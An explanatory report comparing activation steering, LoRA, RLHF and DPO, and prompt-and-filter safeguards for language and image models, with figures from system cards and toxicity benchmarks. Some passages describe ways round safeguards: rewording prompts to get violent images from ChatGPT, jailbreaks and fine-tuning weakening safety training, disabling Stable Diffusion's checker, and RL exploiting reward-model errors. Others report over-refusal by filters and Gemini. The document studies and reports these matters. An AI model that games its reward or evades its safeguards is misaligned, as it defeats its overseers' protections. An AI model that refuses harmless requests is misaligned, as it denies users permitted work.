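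After training, the developer can add γBA to W permanently, which leaves the model's size and speed unchanged. Or she can keep the additions separate, so that a single server can hold many of them and use a different one for each customer. Because γ multiplies the whole addition, she can also turn it up or down later, much like a steering strength, although the effect isn't guaranteed to be gradual. For somebody who wants forty styles, LoRA is therefore a closer alternative to steering than the usual contrast between steering and retraining a whole model suggests.

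LoRA can also match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512 and found that it did so on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided it was applied to all layers and not only the attention layers. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the small matrices could store. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The lab's explanation is that the feedback contains less information than the adapter can hold. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit of feedback per attempt, give 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about three million parameters. The reinforcement learning experiments used maths problems with checkable answers. Human preferences are noisier, but the same argument should apply to them.

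### Learning from comparisons

Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements, usually in a three-step process. OpenAI's data sets for InstructGPT indicate its scale in 2022.

| Step | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | a written answer to each prompt |
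| Reward model | 33,000 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | only the prompts |

About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the second step produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training fits it to the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the odds of winning:

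$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the scores of two answers differ by 1, the formula predicts that a labeller will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

In the third step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Left alone, it would soon find odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. The training target therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model:

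$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

The procedure works, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the usual complaints that reinforcement learning is unstable, needs fresh outputs from the current model for every update, and requires a developer to train and host several large networks at once. The reward model also only approximates human judgment, and training can exploit its mistakes.

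### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the target above. For any reward r, the model that achieves the maximum is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

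so the best model is the reference model with good answers made more likely and bad ones less so. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. If both answers belong to the same prompt, the term with Z(x) is the same for each and cancels. This is why DPO's pairs have to share a prompt, a requirement that unpaired examples don't meet. What remains is a loss that the program can compute directly from the two models' probabilities:

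$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Partway through training with β = 0.1, one pair might have a log-ratio of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The new model is then about seven times as likely as the reference to produce the chosen answer, and about one-twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The logistic function σ maps this to 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

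The size of each update depends on how wrong the model is. For this pair, the weight is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the log-ratios were reversed, it would be 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. A pair with log-ratios of −1 and −6 has the same gap, and therefore the same loss, as the pair above, even though training has made the chosen answer less likely.

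In experiments, direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a much simpler training procedure. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the RLHF algorithm tested, at its best setting. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, the figures were 36% and 26%. The largest models had six billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods rank at the size of commercial chatbots.

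### The same idea for pictures

DPO needs the probability of an output. A language model computes it token by token, but a diffusion model can reach the same picture by countless denoising paths, and their probabilities are impossible to add up. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, uses the denoising error instead. The idea is that a model that is better at removing noise from a picture also gives that picture a higher probability.

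People first choose between two images for the same prompt c. The program then adds noise to both, usually the same noise ε and the same amount of it, and has the new model and a frozen reference estimate it. For the winning image,

$$\mathcal{L}^w = \tfrac12\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x^w_t,c,t)-\varepsilon\big\|^2 - \tfrac12\big\|\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t,c,t)-\varepsilon\big\|^2$$

and the losing image has a matching term, 𝓛ˡ. A negative value means that the new model has become better than the reference at denoising that image. The loss is

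$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta(\mathcal{L}^w-\mathcal{L}^l)\big)$$

This has DPO's weakness too. Suppose the reference makes a squared error of 1.00 on both images, and after some training the new model makes errors of 1.05 on the winner and 1.40 on the loser. Then 𝓛ʷ is 0.025, 𝓛ˡ is 0.2, and the loss has fallen, although the model has become worse at both. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model. Both errors tended to rise while the gap between them widened, and the pictures could get worse. The paper's remedy shrinks the losing image's share of an update whenever that share would raise the winner's error. For small steps, the full calculation guarantees that the winner's error doesn't grow, but it takes too much computation, so the practical version replaces part of it with a fixed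 safety margin.

Developers of large image models use preference training. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how annotators for Alibaba's model compare several images from the same prompt, pick the best and the worst, and can report that all of them are bad. Training on these choices moves the whole model towards what the annotators like on average. That suits people who want generally better pictures, but an illustrator exploring styles may want something most annotators would reject.

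### What a training run costs

Steering researchers usually describe training as effective but expensive. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) calls it slow, limited by what the training data cover, and liable to harm unrelated tasks.

Whether fine-tuning is slow depends on the comparison. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. That is a small addition for the company that built the model, but far too much for a customer who wants one change in tone. The customer's realistic choice is LoRA on a modest data set. According to Hugging Face's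 reproduction guide, *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA needs about 67% of the computing that full fine-tuning does, so it saves more memory than time.

After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of unrelated tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They recovered most of it by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text, although the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, instead reduced reward more and never fully restored the reading scores.

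LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traces most of the forgetting that remains to a few strong new directions in the weight matrices, which full fine-tuning does not produce. Scaling these directions down after training restored much of the model's performance on its original training text and reduced performance on the new task only slightly. A developer can therefore undo some of the side effects without retraining the model.

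Later fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) lists both continued training and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model, as ways around existing controls.

The drawback of training that steering's advocates stress most is that each new behavior needs another run. Combining the results of earlier runs only partly solves this, since Ostermann and colleagues report that separate LoRA additions are still hard to merge cleanly. But training can also teach a model to follow instructions in general, so that users can ask for many new behaviors in words. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet it could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, though it sometimes replied in English. The objection is therefore much weaker for behaviors that users can describe in words.

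### How scarce preference data are

The other main argument for steering was that most goals have no preference data. This argument was stronger before language models became good at writing examples.

AxBench, a benchmark for comparing ways of controlling models, needs training data for hundreds of concepts, from the Golden Gate Bridge to code with syntax errors. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, answer 72 instructions in a way that included the concept. The model they wanted to steer wrote another 72 answers without it. They estimated the cost at less than $0.00006 per example, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent, and the sets for 500 concepts less than $4.50.

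These examples are labelled, but they aren't preference pairs, because the two halves respond to different instructions and the labels don't record which of two answers is better. A developer could easily make pairs by having the unsteered model answer the first 72 instructions as well and treating the answer with the concept as the chosen one. The manufacturer with its old product manuals could have a model rewrite each paragraph in a neutral tone, then use the original as the chosen text and the rewrite as the rejected one. *RealDPO* (2025) applies much the same idea to video, with real footage as the winning example.

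Other shortcuts replace the person who makes the choice. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had a classifier pick the more positive of two film reviews. In *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), a reward model ranks the images. Developers can also reuse public collections such as Pick-a-Pic V2, a set of paired images with preferences. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that several competing methods were trained on it.

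When a capable model can write suitable examples, the price of labels is no longer a good reason to prefer steering. Cheaper examples help steering just as much, since it also needs text sorted into two sets. Steering still takes less time to fit, and its strength can be changed afterwards, though LoRA also allows some adjustment. A small data requirement still matters when no model can write the examples. This may be because the property is too new or too local for the model's training data to cover, the model refuses to write abuse, or the material must not leave the company.

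Human ratings are still needed to check a model's judgements. Rafailov and colleagues asked both people and GPT-4 to choose between summaries produced by DPO and PPO. People chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as they agreed with each other, yet a small change in its prompt reversed the result, and the researchers needed the human ratings to know which prompt to trust.

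People must also decide which outputs are better, and they disagree. InstructGPT's labellers, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed about 73% of the time, and OpenAI had most comparisons labelled only once to save money. A model that generates a million more comparisons will repeat one view of the disputed cases. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that for text affecting a minority, the judgements of people from that group might deserve more weight than the average. Someone has to make that choice before any examples are created.

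## The case for prompts and filters

A company that controls a model with prompts and filters also has to decide which outputs are acceptable, but it can write its rules in ordinary words. It can try a new rule and withdraw it within a day. Prompts and filters also work on models that customers can reach only through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over the internet.

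A filter also does not change the model's abilities. An image that passes is the same image the model would have produced without the filter, so the filter makes the model less useful only when it blocks harmless requests.

Software around the model can use information from multiple runs, such as whether one account has reworded a refused request forty times. It can also withhold a function entirely. Google's video model can change what people in a video appear to say, but the company is restricting this ability for now, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*.

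Auditors can read a system prompt or a content policy without understanding neural networks, and they can test a filter separately on labelled images. But many filters are neural networks too, with weights as hard to interpret as the generator's, and their makers don't always publish test results. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously uncatalogued child abuse images, and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses, though OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index now lists a card for the company's own classifier.

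### The tools

A travel agency might use a system prompt, an instruction placed before every user's message, to tell its assistant to make only pictures of places. The model usually complies because its developer trained it to follow such instructions, but compliance isn't guaranteed. Prompting is simple, but it beat every steering method in Wu and colleagues' AxBench tests on text.

Prompt rewriting puts a language model between the user and the image generator. The user types "harbour at dusk", and the language model expands it into a paragraph about light, boats and camera angle. The same step can make a request safer, for example by removing the name of a real person.

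Negative prompts list what a picture should not contain. They exist because many image models handle the word "without" badly, so a request for a harbour without boats can easily produce boats. The program uses a form of sampling guidance to push each denoising step away from the negative text.

Filters use classifiers to examine either the request (input classifiers) or the result (output classifiers). OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that accepts text and images and returns a score for each category of harm along with a yes-or-no flag. In the simplest design, the filter blocks anything whose score s exceeds a threshold τ. Lowering τ catches more harmful images but also blocks more harmless ones.

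### One request, several checks

Suppose a ChatGPT user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks to see her dressed for the beach. The photograph and the words are each harmless, but together they amount to a request for the kind of edit that caused the Grok scandal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on the image model the company released in September 2026, describes the checks that would apply to such a request.

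A language model first checks requests against OpenAI's policies and refuses any that violate them. If a request passes, a safety reasoning model examines the text and the photograph. OpenAI trained it to reason about what a user intends, so it has a fair chance of detecting what the text and photograph mean together. If it finds no problem, the image generator runs. The safety reasoning model then checks the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.

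OpenAI also adds metadata and an invisible watermark to its pictures. These can help people show later that a picture is AI-generated, but they don't block any content.

### What each layer catches

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, which are for the previous model. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, generated the images, and had an AI grader judge each one ten times. It then counted how many of the violating images each layer would have stopped. In thinking mode, the model reasons about the request before it generates an image.

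| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In instant mode, the image check caught 598 of the 685 violating images, and the prompt check caught only 60 more. If the two checks failed independently, both would have missed about 20 images (685 multiplied by their miss rates, 0.127 and 0.228). They missed 27, so an image that gets past one check is somewhat more likely to get past the other. Adding a second check therefore helps, but less than it would if the failures were independent.

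Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images because OpenAI had trained the model to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. But the filters caught a smaller share of the violating images that remained, probably because these were the borderline or well-disguised cases. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the share of violating images that would have reached a user was almost the same in both modes.

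The card for Images 2.5 reports results by type of harm instead. These are for Sunburst, the higher-quality of its two versions:

| Type of request | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

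Few sexual requests produced a safe image, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. The percentages are consistent with a set of 193 sexual prompts, one of which got an unsafe image through. Images 2.0 let through 2.07% on the same test, which would be four prompts. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant. Protection was weakest for wrongdoing, perhaps because an illegal scheme is harder to recognise in a picture than a naked body.

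All these results come from prompts the company chose and a grader it ran. If the grader and the filters miss the same kinds of content, the true number of misses is higher than reported. The prompt set was also fixed, so the results don't measure performance against real attackers, who learn from each refusal.

*A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, reported much lower figures on the public benchmark T2ISafety. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. The tests differ too much to compare these figures with OpenAI's. Still, rewriting prompts seems to lead to less harmful failures than blocking them. In the evaluation, Google's model tended to alter the prompt and generate a safer image, while Seedream either blocked the request or, when its filter failed, was liable to produce a highly toxic image.

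Google discloses less than OpenAI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists dataset filtering, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and product-level safety filtering, but gives no figure for how much any of them catches. Both companies have since released newer image models. Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026) covers Google's, and Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) covers OpenAI's.

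### Steering is missing from the cards

The cards for Images 2.0, Images 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image don't mention activation steering, and no large provider appears to disclose using it in a public image product. The nearest well-known example is "Golden Gate Claude", a text chatbot that Anthropic made public for about a day in May 2024 as a research demonstration, not a safety measure. Researchers had turned up the model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot brought up the bridge in almost every answer.

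These companies can change any activation in their own models, so lack of access can't explain the absence. They may find that training and filters work well enough, or they may use steering without saying so, since a system card doesn't list every component of a product.

### Small changes of wording

Many different prompts can describe the same picture, so a rule that blocks one may miss another. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexually explicit images by slightly changing a popular joke prompt. OpenAI added new measures, but the researchers said small changes could still get past them.

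An output check is less exposed to this because it examines the picture, regardless of the prompt. This is probably one reason the image check did better than the prompt check in OpenAI's test.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

In its safety report on GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI (2025) measured the effect of adding another safeguard, which let the chat model refuse requests. The share of unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, but the share of unnecessary refusals more than doubled, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

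In ordinary use the balance can be worse, because most people ask for harmless things. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a filter catches 96% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it stops 960 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. Mediasat reports that users make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. At that scale, a filter that wrongly blocked just 0.1% of harmless pictures would block about four million of them a week.

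Complaints from users give some idea of who is harmed when filters block too much. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user wrote that the safety filter had begun to block whole categories of clothing and had made the tool useless for fashion work. In *API Issue*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the API refused requests that ChatGPT accepted, even with moderation set to low. These are single reports and don't show how common the problem is.

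### Gemini's pictures of people

The best-known example of a misapplied correction came from Google in February 2024. Image models of the time often drew doctors and chief executives as white men, a bias learned from their training images. Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people, which made sense for a request such as "a doctor". But Gemini did the same for historical scenes, and users who asked for German soldiers in 1943 got Black and Asian people in uniforms resembling the Wehrmacht's.

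Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February and began to restore the feature only in late August. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range of people. He added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused some ordinary prompts.

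It isn't certain which kind of control was at fault. Some users got Gemini to print what looked like rewritten prompts with ethnic terms added, which would suggest prompt rewriting, but "tuning" can also mean training. Either way, the correction gave too little weight to the user's request, and a fixed steering vector could make the same mistake. The case also shows a limit to the speed of outside control, since Google could switch the feature off almost at once but needed six months to bring it back.

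### Filters that anyone can remove

A filter on a company's own server is hard for a user to remove, but a filter that comes with a downloadable model is not. Stable Diffusion, the open image model, has long come with a safety checker, a separate classifier built on CLIP. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gives its purpose as identifying "NSFW" images, short for "not safe for work". It compares the finished picture's CLIP vector E_I with stored vectors c_k for unwanted concepts. In outline, it blocks the picture if

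$$\cos(E_I, c_k) > \tau_k \quad \text{for any } k$$

The generator works without the checker. In Hugging Face's widely used software library for running such models, a user can turn it off by setting one option to "None". Javier Rando and colleagues also found in 2022 that the checker looked only for sexual content and ignored violence and gore.

### Why a filter can't make half a watercolour

A filter is almost no help to an illustrator who wants her picture of a harbour to look a little more like a watercolour, because it can only return the existing picture or nothing. She could generate many pictures, use a classifier to score each for style, and keep the closest match. If a share p of the pictures has the right strength of watercolour style, finding one takes 1/p attempts on average, or fifty when p is 2%. Other details, such as the boats, would also change with each attempt.

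Prompts are more useful because they change the picture itself. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises users to describe the subject, composition, style and constraints, then refine one thing at a time and look at the result. She can ask for looser brushwork or paler washes, but she can't know in advance how much each phrase will change the picture, or whether it will also move the boats. According to Mediasat, OpenAI's newest API has graded settings for the level of detail and for how much the model plans a scene before drawing it. Neither would let her set the strength of the watercolour.

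## Whether steering reduces unsafe text as much as training does

Rodríguez and colleagues made the most direct comparison of steering with safety training, using toxic text to test LinEAS, their method for fitting steering maps at all layers together. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they called LinEAS "on par with far more involved finetuning approaches". In the NeurIPS version later that year, they called it "competitive with oracle-dependent methods", meaning methods that can consult the classifier that grades the test. The newer wording is more careful, as it needed to be given the figures in the first version, which are the ones used here.

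### The same 32 sentences for both

The researchers took 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They used these sentences to steer four models: Qwen-1.5B, Gemma2-2B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-7B, where the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters.

Each model then responded to openings from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and to Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder set of prompts designed to get past a model's protections. The researchers repeated the whole procedure four times and averaged the results.

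Rodríguez and colleagues compared LinEAS, a steering method, with a LoRA trained by reinforcement learning. The LoRA's rewards came from the same classifier that graded the test, which gave it an advantage. They chose this setup deliberately so that LinEAS would be measured against a strong baseline.

The table shows the percentage of responses that the classifier flagged as toxic.

| Model | RTP: no control | RTP: LinEAS | RTP: trained LoRA | TET: no control | TET: LinEAS | TET: trained LoRA |
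|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 23.09 | 12.70 | 7.94 |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 13.39 | 4.02 | 3.47 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 | 2.30 | 1.97 | 18.62 | 12.09 | 5.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 1.88 | 1.30 | 25.16 | 15.39 | 6.59 |

On the easier prompts, steering can fairly be described as "on par" with training for the two smaller models. The difference on Gemma2-2B is one response in a thousand, which is too small to favor either method. The trained LoRA did better on the two larger models, and its 0.58-point lead on Qwen-7B is larger than the spread between runs for either method.

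On the harder TET prompts, the claim holds only for Gemma2-2B. Without control, Qwen-7B gave about 640 toxic responses to the 2,546 prompts. LinEAS reduced this to about 390 and the LoRA to about 170. LinEAS also left more than twice as many toxic responses as the LoRA on DeepSeek-7B. Across all the models, the LoRA removed 66% to 74% of the toxic responses, while LinEAS removed 35% to 70%.

The trained LoRA's reported spread between runs on TET is oddly small, at 0.01 percentage points or less, given that its exam scores varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points between the same runs. Somebody may have left these spreads as fractions when converting the averages to percentages, in which case 0.01 means a full point. The gaps on DeepSeek-7B and the two Qwen models, about 5 to 9 points, would still be much larger than that spread, but the half-point gap on Gemma2-2B would fall within it.

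Both methods did little damage to the models, and training did no more than steering despite reducing unsafe text further. The LoRA lowered each model's MMLU score by 0.2 to 0.6 points, while LinEAS lowered it by 0.2 to 1.0. The LoRA's drop was smaller on three of the four models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by at most 0.6 with the LoRA and 0.7 with LinEAS.

### Why Gemma2-2B looks so good

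Most of the good results for LinEAS, including the headline 5.5-fold reduction, come from one model, Gemma2-2B, which may have been an unusually favourable case.

Rodríguez and colleagues tried each of their steering methods on several types of layer and reported the type that worked best overall. LinEAS worked best on a group of normalisation layers. Gemma2-2B has twice as many of these as of the layers that suited Lin-AcT, the quicker predecessor of LinEAS, so LinEAS trained 0.24 million parameters on this model and Lin-AcT trained 0.12 million. On the other three models, both methods trained the same number. Gemma2-2B is also the only model on which LinEAS beat Lin-AcT by a wide margin on the harder prompts, with 4.02% toxic responses against 7.76%. On Qwen-7B the figures were 15.39% and 16.04%, a difference within the spread between runs, and on DeepSeek-7B Lin-AcT did slightly better.

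The extra places to intervene might explain part of the result, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the joint fitting. Giving Lin-AcT the same layers and plotting toxicity against MMLU for both methods could test this.

A deployer with only a few minutes might reasonably conclude that Lin-AcT is good enough, since it takes seconds to fit and is only slightly less effective on three of the four models.

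### What the trained LoRA had and what it lacked

The LoRA had two advantages over LinEAS: it was trained with a toxicity classifier, and the same classifier graded the final test. A company would have the first advantage in practice, since anybody can download a toxicity classifier, but it wouldn't normally test a model with the classifier it trained on. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit gaps in the reward, such as insults phrased in a way the classifier doesn't recognise, and a test that uses the same classifier misses them too. LinEAS never used the classifier, so its scores are a more reliable estimate. A second classifier, or a few hundred human ratings, would show how much of training's lead is real.

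The LoRA's other advantage was that it learned from far more text. Both methods started from the same few sentences, but in reinforcement learning the model repeatedly writes new text and gets a score for each piece. LinEAS had only the activations that its 64 sentences produced.

The comparison favors steering in another respect, because it uses only 32 prompts. Public collections contain many thousands, so nobody training a model for safety would stop at 32, and a LoRA trained on more varied prompts would probably do better on an unfamiliar set such as TET. Rodríguez and colleagues also found LinEAS reliable with 1,024 sentences, but they designed it for small data and treat that as its main use.

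Outsiders can check part of this comparison. The instructions that Rodríguez and colleagues published with their code include the full command for LinEAS on Qwen-1.5B, but none for the trained LoRA.

### What the classifier can't tell

Toxicity rates below 1% depend heavily on the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If the true toxicity rate is r, the measured rate is

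$$m = 0.8\,r + 0.005\,(1-r)$$

The measured rates for Gemma2-2B on RTP, 4.00% before steering and 0.73% after, would then correspond to true rates of about 4.4% and 0.3%. LinEAS would have cut toxicity by a factor of 15 rather than 5.5, and most of the texts still flagged would be harmless. These error rates are invented, and a classifier that misses subtle insults would make the estimated reduction smaller instead. But they show that a ratio between two small percentages means little unless we know the classifier's error rates.

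The classifier also detects only one kind of harm, rude or hateful language. A polite, accurate recipe for a poison isn't toxic by its definition, and neither is calmly worded medical misinformation. These figures therefore don't measure many kinds of unsafe text.

The rates are also averages over prompts. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, a 2026 paper, describes the aim of this kind of work as lowering expected toxicity while preserving quality, and both methods succeed by that standard. They do much worse against someone who keeps trying. With ten randomly chosen TET prompts, the chance of getting at least one toxic response from Qwen-7B is 94% without any control, 81% with LinEAS (1 − 0.8461¹⁰) and 49% with the trained LoRA. Training is clearly better here, but 49% is still too high for a safeguard.

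### A broken model scores best

Applying Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) at every layer produced the lowest toxicity rates in the experiment, below those of both LinEAS and the trained LoRA. CAA adds an average difference to the activations.

| Model | Setting | Toxic on TET (%) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | no control | 13.39 | 14.79 | 53.03 |
| Gemma2-2B | CAA, middle layer only | 14.04 | 14.88 | 51.49 |
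| Gemma2-2B | CAA, every layer | 2.44 | 23.52 | 26.86 |
| DeepSeek-7B | no control | 18.62 | 8.49 | 48.31 |
| DeepSeek-7B | CAA, middle layer only | 19.07 | 8.73 | 44.76 |
| DeepSeek-7B | CAA, every layer | 0.33 | over 1,000 | 23.14 |

Steering made Gemma2-2B less toxic than the trained LoRA did, but its MMLU score fell to 27, barely above the 25 expected from random guessing. DeepSeek-7B could no longer predict ordinary English. It therefore helps to check a detoxification paper's utility scores before its toxicity scores.

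The likely cause is that steering corrects each layer as if it had not corrected the earlier ones. The problem is severe here because each block of these models adds its output to a running sum, so anything added early stays in. If adding 4 once would close the gap between toxic and harmless sentences, adding 4 at each of Gemma2-2B's 26 layers shifts the sum by 104.

This isn't a fair test of CAA, though. The researchers left its steering strength at 1 but tuned the strength of ITI-C, the method they compared it with. They also gave CAA only 32 unpaired sentences per set, too few for stable results. Weaker steering at several layers might have produced a result between no effect and collapse.

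Steering strength complicates every comparison, because raising it usually lowers both toxicity and utility. A table with one row per method shows only one point on each method's trade-off curve. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues instead compare methods by their Pareto fronts, the settings that no other setting beats on both toxicity and utility. They report that adjusting the strength for each token improves this front, and that their method beats three other kinds of conditional steering. Plotting the same curve for a trained LoRA, by scaling its added weights up and down, would be a better test than the table of single points.

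### Small models without manners

The four models are small and appear to be base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Two of them appear in the published code as gemma-2-2b and qwen2.5-1.5b, the names of the base versions.

The researchers put "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each input. On RTP, toxicity rose on three of the four models, reaching 6.80% on Qwen-7B, while on TET it fell slightly on all four. The prompt may have worked poorly because base models aren't trained to follow instructions, and the word "toxic" in it may even have increased toxicity. A chatbot with that training would probably respond better, so the experiment isn't evidence against using prompts in commercial products.

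It also does not show what steering adds to a model that has already had thorough safety training. Few companies would give customers a raw base model, and the toxic text that remains after safety training may be harder to remove.

Steering can work on somewhat larger models. *Whispering Experts*, a 2024 Apple paper, tested an earlier method called AURA on models from 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. AURA reduces each neuron's activation according to the probability that a toxic sentence activates the neuron more than a harmless one does. At 0.5, the neuron doesn't distinguish between the two, so AURA leaves it unchanged. AURA halves the activation at 0.75 and switches the neuron off at 1. Users don't need to choose how strongly to steer. AURA reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 2.2 and raised perplexity by 0.72.

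It is less clear whether steering keeps up with training as models grow. LinEAS removed 45% of toxic TET responses on Qwen-1.5B and 39% on Qwen-7B, while the trained LoRA removed 66% and 74%. The gap widened from 21 to 35 percentage points, which is a concern for steering much larger models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### AxBench: 500 concepts and a stricter score

AxBench, the benchmark discussed earlier, compares many more methods. Wu and colleagues tested them on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, this time using versions trained to follow instructions. They steered at two layers of each model, giving four tasks with 500 concepts each.

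The task is to answer an everyday instruction while working in the concept. Asked how to boil an egg and steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge, the model should explain the egg and mention the bridge. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether the concept is there (c), whether the answer deals with the instruction (i), and whether the text is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

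$$s = \frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1i+\frac1f}$$

and zero if any of the three is zero. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 give nothing, although their ordinary average would be 1.33. The collapsed DeepSeek-7B could not have done well on such a score.

For steering methods, half of the test instructions served to pick the best strength for each concept, and the other half to measure the result. These are the overall scores out of 2, averaged over the two tasks for each model:

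| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
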